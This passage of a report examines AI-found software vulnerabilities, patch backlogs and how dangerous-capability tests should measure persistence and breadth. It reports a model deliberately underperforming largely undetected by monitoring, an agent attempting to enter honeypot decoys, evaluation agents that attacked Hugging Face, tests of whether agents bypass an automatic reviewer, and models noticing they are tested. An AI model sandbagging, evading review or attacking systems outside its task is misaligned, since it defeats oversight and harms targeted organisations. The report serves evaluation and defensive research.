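|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found by the models | 37,966 |
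| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

The outside firms had checked only about one in six of the possible flaws and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without this check, sometimes because the maintainers asked for them. Maintainers had fixed 12% of the flaws reported to them.

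The backlog of unfixed flaws is growing. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws, and maintainers had fixed 97 of them. Over the next 164 days it reported about 21 more per day, while maintainers fixed about three. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the 4,458 flaws still open in November, even if Anthropic reported no new ones.

These counts may make the problem look worse than it is. Anthropic said in May that it was probably missing some fixes and that many reports were still recent. Maintainers may also decide that a real flaw isn't worth fixing. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found that Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, but the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

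Garrity also found that the dashboard showed 421 fixes in September, while Anthropic's detailed list showed 202. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) had already complained that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic publishes details only after a waiting period, which protects users but makes its claims harder to check.

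Still, the maintainers' requests are good evidence of a shortage. Some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design fixes. CIS's *Security Stagflation* reports that backlogs have forced programmes that pay for bug reports, including curl's, to close.

Companies fix their own code much faster than open-source projects do. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says the difference is largely because open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a slower reporting process. Models can therefore write many of the fixes, but someone with the time and authority still has to accept them.

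### How quickly attackers exploit flaws and organisations patch them

A released fix protects users only once they install it. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) measured how organisations handled flaws that the US government lists as already used by attackers. The median time to fix one completely rose from 32 days to 43, and the share that organisations fixed completely fell from 38% to 26%. The typical organisation had 50% more of these flaws to fix than the year before.

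Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026) measures how soon attackers exploited 495 vulnerabilities that VulnCheck added to its own list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. The median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Attackers exploited 23.4% of the flaws on or before the day of publication, compared with 28.9% in 2025.

Verizon's 43 days apply to flaws that attackers were already using, so every one of those days can be dangerous. For nearly a quarter of Garrity's flaws, even an organisation that installed every fix immediately could have been too late. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that organisations are 37 days ahead of attackers.

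Other measures look worse for defenders, partly because they count different things. Google's average time to exploit was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security, and has since fallen to minus seven days, though a few very early attacks can distort this average. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* found that organisations fixed 88% of 52 flaws more slowly than attackers exploited them, but Qualys chose high-profile cases, where attackers are likely to be quick. Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed severe flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. Google, Qualys and Rapid7 all sell security products or services.

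The increase in discovered flaws has not yet led to a matching rise in early attacks. Garrity found that attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, much the same as in 2024 and 2025, even though 45% more flaws were published than in the previous six months. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers found with AI, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all flaws. This fits Herley's view that attackers already had more openings than they could use. But exploitation is often discovered months later, and these figures end before Google reported agents that turn published fixes into exploits.

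The slowest stage therefore depends on who has to act. Volunteer maintainers struggle to check reports and write fixes, and the organisations that use the software struggle to install them. Many known weaknesses can be fixed without further discovery or new code. Verizon found that it took almost eight months to resolve half of the weak passwords and permission mistakes in suppliers' cloud accounts, and a better search for vulnerabilities would not have shortened that time.

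Agents might eventually write and install fixes too. Adkins and colleagues imagine networks that repair themselves, where organisations fix software without waiting for its maker. They note that this would raise questions about whether the fixes are correct and who is liable if they are not. An agent that keeps trying until a fix passes a test may still break something the test doesn't cover.

### When defenders notice the search

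Attackers can search a copy of open-source software for flaws in private, so defenders can notice them only when they turn to live systems. The more systems attackers try, the more likely defenders are to notice. If one system in 1,000 is a monitored decoy, an attacker who tries ten systems has a 99% chance of avoiding the decoys, but one who tries 10,000 will hit about ten. VulnCheck's decoys recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 exploited flaws and missed the rest, no doubt partly because a decoy can attract an attack on a program only if it appears to run that program.

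Detection hurts attackers most when they rely on a zero-day, and it limits how widely they can use one. As Schneier explained in 2014, the more widely attackers use a zero-day, the sooner the software's maker learns of it and releases a fix. An attacker who guesses weak passwords loses much less from being detected, because defenders already know about the problem and have left it unfixed.

Organisations have become somewhat better at noticing intruders. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, they found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024, according to Google Cloud. These figures don't cover intrusions that nobody noticed, and several victims of Anthropic's test agents did not notice theirs. Routers and other devices at the edge of a network often cannot run standard monitoring software. Some intruders have stayed on them for nearly 400 days, while organisations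 commonly keep activity records for only 90 days.

### Well-funded software, old devices and small organisations

Firefox comes close to the best case for defenders. Mozilla has the source code, staff who can check and fix flaws, and a way to send updates to its users. It fixed all 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview helped it find in one version. If vulnerabilities in such software run out, a sustained search should eventually favour Mozilla over attackers with similar models.

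Tireless search favors attackers when the target is an old router whose maker no longer issues updates. Defenders won't fix any of its flaws, so the total number hardly matters. Each new discovery gives attackers another way in, and the owner's main remedy is to replace the router or disconnect it. In early 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a directive on the risk from unsupported edge devices. Another directive recommends fixing the most dangerous flaws within three days, which is impossible when no fix exists.

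Specialised industrial equipment may fall in between. Borah (2026), in *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity*, suggests that models are weakest on old and custom-built systems because they were trained on little of that code. This could protect the owners for a while, but Borah warns that an attacker who knows such systems well could supply the missing knowledge.

Small organisations often use well-maintained software but install its updates late. Smart Industry's *SMBs, manufacturers are the most vulnerable to cyberattacks, Verizon report finds* (2026) reports that small and medium-sized businesses made up 96% of known ransomware victims, and attributes this to limited resources and slow patching. The percentage doesn't show that they face a higher risk, since most businesses are small. In Garrity's figures, a third of the newly exploited flaws were in software for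 managing websites, many of them in WordPress add-ons, which a small business may install once and then forget. If the add-on updates itself, the business benefits from other people's searches for flaws without doing anything, but otherwise a published fix may help attackers before the business installs it.

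## What tests of dangerous capabilities should measure

A model that cannot find a flaw in Firefox may still be able to break into a thousand small businesses through old website add-ons. To judge how dangerous it is, evaluators need to know how hard a target it can defeat, how many ordinary ones it can defeat, what each success costs and whether it stops when it should. So far they have focused mostly on the hardest targets.

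### What a peak-skill test shows

In a peak-skill test, evaluators give a model a task near the limit of what any model can do and see whether it ever succeeds. A recent example is the cyber range Zero Energy, the subject of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The range simulates a company network whose design went through threat modelling and a security review. AISI did not plant a way in, so an agent has to find a weakness the designers overlooked.

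*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model, solved the range in all 12 of its runs. This implies a success rate of at least 78% on this network, at 95% confidence. AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer could do with it.

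The result also weakens an objection to Breunig's comparison with proof of work, which is that AISI's earlier ranges always contained a complete path for the attacker, while a carefully secured network might not. Zero Energy turned out to contain a complete path that nobody had put there, although a single network is little evidence of how many others contain one.

Success on a peak-skill test is much more informative than failure, because one success proves the model can do the task, while a failure may come from a small budget, poor tools or a refusal. A model could also fail on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI told the model to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge. The model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, and the first stage of OpenAI's monitoring system caught almost none of the deliberate mistakes. OpenAI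 concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that underperformed covertly.

### What it can miss about persistence

Evaluators may stop a run too early. According to McFadyen and colleagues, many evaluations still set modest token budgets and let the model submit only one answer, which they compare to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. A success rate may also seem to level off because runs reached a limit on turns or time. Evaluators also stop runs to save money. In their tests outside hacking, McFadyen and colleagues ended a run after three equivalent answers in a row. Such a rule is sensible for most purposes, but it would hide any success that comes from plain repetition.

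A hard task also provides almost no information about breadth. Irregular tests models on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges whose hardest level is called Elite. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the newer model left most Medium and Hard challenges unsolved, and that neither model solved an Elite one. Yet both models found and exploited zero-days in real systems, and GPT-6 Astra found several that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. An evaluator who looked only at Elite scores would have seen no difference between the two models.

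An agent's tendency to keep going is separate from its skill. An agent that gives up after an hour doesn't benefit from a ten-hour budget, and one that never gives up may attack systems outside its task. A test that records only whether the agent captured the flag doesn't show how often it met an obstacle or whether it broke a rule to get past one.

The largest of these gaps is breadth, meaning the share of ordinary systems an agent could break into. Evaluators already measure depth when they give a model many long runs at one hard task, and AISI did this fairly well with runs of up to 100 million tokens. Developers have also begun to test whether agents stop, but far fewer tests measure breadth.

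### What the companies' thresholds cover

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

Under the April 2025 version of the framework, a model reaches the High level in hacking if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

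OpenAI's later explanation of High puts more weight on skill. As TechInformed summarises it, a High model could either develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or meaningfully assist complex, stealthy intrusions. Neither description fits an agent that guesses default passwords on a hundred thousand devices. At the time, OpenAI also linked the rise in hacking ability to models working alone for longer, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Axios described this longer autonomous work as opening the way to brute-force attacks.

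Critical is clearly about skill against hardened systems. Under OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can do either of two things:

- develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help;
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack from beginning to end against hardened targets, given only a general goal.

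The word "many" brings in some breadth, but only across well-defended systems.

Google DeepMind once had a threshold much closer to measuring how many weak targets a model could attack. The first version of its safety framework, from May 2024, included a level for models that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security. The campaign of September 2026, in which agents working alone broke into about 100 companies, seems to closely match that level. A February 2025 version added a level for models that make high-impact attacks at least ten times cheaper. Anthropic's October 2024 policy set no formal threshold for hacking and treated it as an ability needing further investigation. Both companies have since revised their policies.

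### How OpenAI has applied its thresholds

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats all three models in the family as High, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. Irregular had found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest, could exploit high-impact zero-days in several real systems. Finding some zero-days is therefore not enough for a Critical rating.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. Before it had proof, it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. By 1 September it had concluded that the model met the Critical threshold, and it released the model two days later. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI has since placed both GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at the Critical level.

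The evidence for GPT-6 Astra came mostly from hard targets. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests, the model broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the machine. The model also combined several new flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account. These results show great skill and closely match the threshold's wording.

GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% on *ExploitBench*, the set of 41 known bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine. This score reflects some repetition as well as skill, because OpenAI gave the model five attempts at each bug and full credit if any attempt ran code of the model's choice. A model that succeeded in only 40% of its attempts at each bug would still get full credit for 92% of the bugs on average.

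The model's memory of published bugs may also have raised the score. In one task, it failed to exploit the bug it had been given, so it recalled a different published bug and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 bugs that became public after the model's training data ended. On this set, GPT-6 Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far fewer tokens, and it used two zero-days.

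For *ExploitBench*, the system card states the number of attempts and refers to several levels of reasoning effort. It also says that all its results are a lower bound, because longer runs or better tools might reveal more. AISI states a token limit, such as 50 million per CTF run, which makes it easier to judge how many more tokens an attacker could use.

OpenAI has retired two older tests, CVE-Bench and its own CTF tasks, because they had become too easy. CVE-Bench measured attacks on web applications, and Kassianik and colleagues describe it as closer to real websites than ordinary CTF tasks are. Evaluators can no longer use a test that every new model passes to rank models by skill, but they can still use it to measure how quickly the price of a routine break-in is falling. If they drop such tests, they lose some of their best evidence about persistence.

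OpenAI already measures persistence in one set of tests, which check whether people can trick a model into giving dangerous help. An automated attacker makes up to *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it never gives unsafe help. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of working, the model would pass 99% of the time against one attempt but only 37% against 100. OpenAI plots the results against the number of attempts, and evaluators could present hacking results the same way.

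### Six changes to the tests

Researchers have proposed or begun to use several changes to these tests that would show how persistent an agent is. The table lists the main advantage and limits of each change.

| Change | What it could catch | Main cost | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot success against budget | Ability that a low limit hides | Long runs, above all on tasks the model fails | Harm from attacks on many targets |
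| Disclose limits and refusals | Low scores that come from the test's set-up | Very little | Abilities nobody tested |
| Report cost per success | Cheap models that often fail but still pay off | Careful accounting | Tasks never solved, and an attacker's other costs |
| Test many ordinary systems | Breadth against known weaknesses | Building hundreds of realistic systems | New attacks on hardened systems |
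| Add active defenders | Agents that succeed only when nobody is watching | Skilled staff or good defensive agents | Danger to organisations with no such defenders |
| Set blocked tasks with no permitted solution | Agents that break rules instead of stopping | Strict isolation and monitoring | Agents that recognise the test |

#### Success against budget

Evaluators can plot the number of tasks solved against budget by paying only for the runs with the largest budget. Kassianik and colleagues ran DeepSeek v4 Flash with a limit of $2.10, then counted how many tasks it would have solved with a limit of $0.80. The same method works for any smaller budget, as long as the agent would not have behaved differently with less to spend. That is a fair assumption here because the agents did not know their budgets.

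McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at the same budgets over a wide range, because results at large budgets indicate what a well-funded attacker could do and results at small ones show how many people could afford to do it.

Showing that a model cannot do something is much more expensive. Suppose a model has failed 20 hard tasks, and evaluators want to rule out a success rate above 1.5% on each. They need about 200 failures per task, or 4,000 runs. Failed runs tend to use the whole budget, so at $50 each the test would cost $200,000. A developer could afford that for a major release, but a university or a small evaluation company would struggle to. Evaluators could save money by running extra attempts only on the tasks whose results would change their decision.

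#### Limits and refusals

Developers can easily disclose the number of runs, the limits on each run, the tools and feedback the agent received, and how often it refused. Refusals can greatly lower a score. In the tests by Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol scored low on Cybench entirely because of refusals, and it succeeded in all 11 attempts that it did not refuse.

To deal with this problem in biology, OpenAI also calculates a second score that counts refusals as successes, which gives an upper limit. On Cybench, the same method would give GPT-5.6 Sol a range from 9.4% to 100%. With a range this wide, readers would see immediately that they can learn almost nothing about the model's skill from the test. Testing a version without safeguards, as AISI did with Zero Energy, would narrow the range.

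#### Cost per success

A developer that reports only the cost of successful runs leaves out the failed runs an attacker would also pay for. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs were substantially cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol's at the same assumed price per token. That is good evidence that Astra is more efficient, but it doesn't show the cost per success. If one run in 20 succeeds, and a successful run costs $10 and a failed one $30, an attacker would spend $580 per success, $570 of it on failed runs.

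Token prices change quickly, so evaluators should publish the number of tokens as well as the cost in dollars. Readers could then recalculate the cost when prices fall.

#### Many ordinary systems

A test of breadth has to combine two measurements. The expected number of break-ins is

*N* · *e* · *s*,

where *N* is the number of systems an attacker tries, *e* is the share with a known weakness and *s* is the share of those that the agent can exploit. Evaluators can measure *s* on prepared systems, but they need surveys of real systems for *e*. If an attacker tries 100,000 systems, 2% have a known weakness and the agent can exploit half of those, it breaks into about 1,000.

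Alternatively, evaluators could build a sample that looks like real organisations, including the many with no obvious weakness. An agent that broke into 3 of 300 would score 1%, which would look like failure on a normal leaderboard. Across 100,000 similar systems, the same rate would mean about 1,000 break-ins. The estimate would be rough, since 3 successes in 300 are compatible with a rate from 0.2% to 2.9%, or about 200 to 2,900 break-ins.

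Which weaknesses a test includes matters more than how many servers it contains. If evaluators copy one weakness onto a hundred servers, they mostly measure whether the agent can exploit that weakness. Evaluators would also have to replace old weaknesses regularly as organisations fix them and attackers move on to others. A government agency may be better placed than a developer to do this, because it can learn from the break-ins that organisations report to it.

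#### Active defenders

Adding defenders makes a test more realistic, but the result then depends on their skill. Using agents as defenders would cost less than hiring people, though spending more on them may not make them better. Kassianik and colleagues also tested models on investigating a recorded break-in. When they doubled DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20, its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The best models used fewer searches and chose them more carefully. The questions were about past events, so the results are only limited evidence of how well models would stop an attack in progress.

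An easier first step would be to record every action that should set off an alarm. Evaluators could then calculate how far each run would have got if a defender had shut the agent out after one, five or twenty alarms. This would separate quiet agents from those that succeed by trying everything, though it would not show how an agent would change its behaviour after being noticed.

#### Blocked tasks

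After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from *ExploitGym*, some of them impossible, and added honeypots, decoy systems that the agent should leave alone. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into the decoys in 56% of tests. GPT-6 Astra never tried to, and still solved some of the tasks properly.

OpenAI also tested what an agent does when an automatic reviewer rejects one of its actions. The agent could stop, look for a safer alternative, retry a similar command or find a way around the reviewer. OpenAI counted the last two as failures, so an agent could fail through simple persistence, just by retrying. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around the reviewer.

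These results are encouraging, and they matter for defenders too. A security company needs an agent that searches hard for flaws but stays within the systems it has permission to test. OpenAI describes this as the aim of *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model it trained for this work. But finding no violations does not prove that the tendency has gone. Zero violations in 100 runs would still be compatible with a rate of 3%, and a popular model may complete millions of tasks. The models may also detect that they are in a test. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra.

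Blocked tasks measure whether an agent respects limits, but that restraint offers little protection against a criminal who orders the agent to continue. To measure how much an attacker could gain from a large budget, evaluators should also count how many failed runs ended because the agent gave up and how many reached the budget limit. If most agents gave up early, a larger budget would add little until someone changed their instructions or training.

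Such tests can be dangerous themselves. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking *ExploitGym* at the time, so evaluators need to isolate agents properly and watch them closely. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

### The case for testing peak skill

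The worst attacks may require skill that persistence cannot replace. The *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe only if it involves thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a shallow break-in costs its victim $50,000, it would take two million break-ins to cause $100 billion in damage. In the September 2026 campaign, about 8% of targets were breached, at a token cost of $50 per break-in. At those rates, an attacker would have to try 25 million targets and spend $100 million. Few attackers could find that many suitable victims, let alone attack them all without defenders responding. A single attack on a power grid or a widely used operating system could plausibly do more harm.

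Peak-skill tests can also give an early warning. OpenAI's tests raised the possibility of Critical ability nearly four weeks before the company released GPT-6 Astra, and it used that time to strengthen the model's safeguards. A test on ordinary systems might not have triggered the same response, because earlier models could already break into many of them. New abilities tend to spread to cheaper models. GPT-6.2 Sol reached the Critical level only about eleven weeks after OpenAI first rated a model Critical.

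Defenders already know how to stop most low-skill attacks, and the same precautions work against both agents and people. But they can't install a fix for a flaw that only the attacker knows about. If a developer can delay or restrict just one ability, it makes sense to choose the ability to find such flaws.

Restricting a model because it can carry out shallow attacks may achieve little. Criminals who lose access can use another model, and many of these attacks need no AI at all. Restricting the only model that can break a hardened browser makes much more difference, at least until other models can do the same.

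These arguments are good reasons to keep peak-skill tests and to give them the most weight in deciding how to protect the strongest models. They are weaker reasons to ignore breadth, because known defences protect only the organisations that use them, and many are slow to adopt them. An attack that reuses someone else's exploit can also cause enormous damage, as NotPetya did.

Harm below the level of a catastrophe also adds up. Suppose a model creates a 1% chance each year of an attack that does $10 billion in damage. The average loss is $100 million a year, the same as from 2,000 break-ins that cost victims $50,000 each. At $50 per break-in, the tokens for all 2,000 would cost an attacker $100,000. One enormous loss is worse than many small ones with the same total, because a society can recover from the small ones more easily. But a framework limited to severe harm will leave out most ordinary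 victims.

### Where breadth tests matter most

A breadth test would probably not change how OpenAI treats its strongest models, because their skill already puts them at the highest level. It could change how developers and governments treat models one or two steps below, which are more likely to fail a peak-skill test but could still succeed against weak targets.

This is especially important for models that anyone can download, since their developers cannot withdraw them or limit how many tries a user makes. Reflection released one such model, Beam, in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes a section on offensive hacking and an independent evaluation by Irregular. It also reports that Beam needs a quarter to a third as much computing power to run as many models of its class.

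A more efficient model makes persistence cheaper without necessarily adding skill. If a task has a 2% chance of success per try, an attacker who can afford 50 tries has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A model that allows three times as many tries for the same money raises that chance to 95%. A test of peak skill would give both models the same score, but a test that reports cost per success would show the difference.

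Beam declines or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged across several kinds of harm. Such safeguards can stop a casual user, but a persistent one can rephrase the request, and people who run a downloaded model on their own machines can also retrain it to refuse less. Evaluators should therefore test downloadable models without their safeguards and with budgets at least as large as a serious criminal could afford. They should do this before the models are released, because a release cannot be undone.

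If the developer releases the model anyway, defenders could still use the results to decide which weaknesses to fix first. Evaluators could list the ordinary weaknesses that a cheap agent exploits most reliably, and share the list with software makers and national security agencies without publishing the methods.
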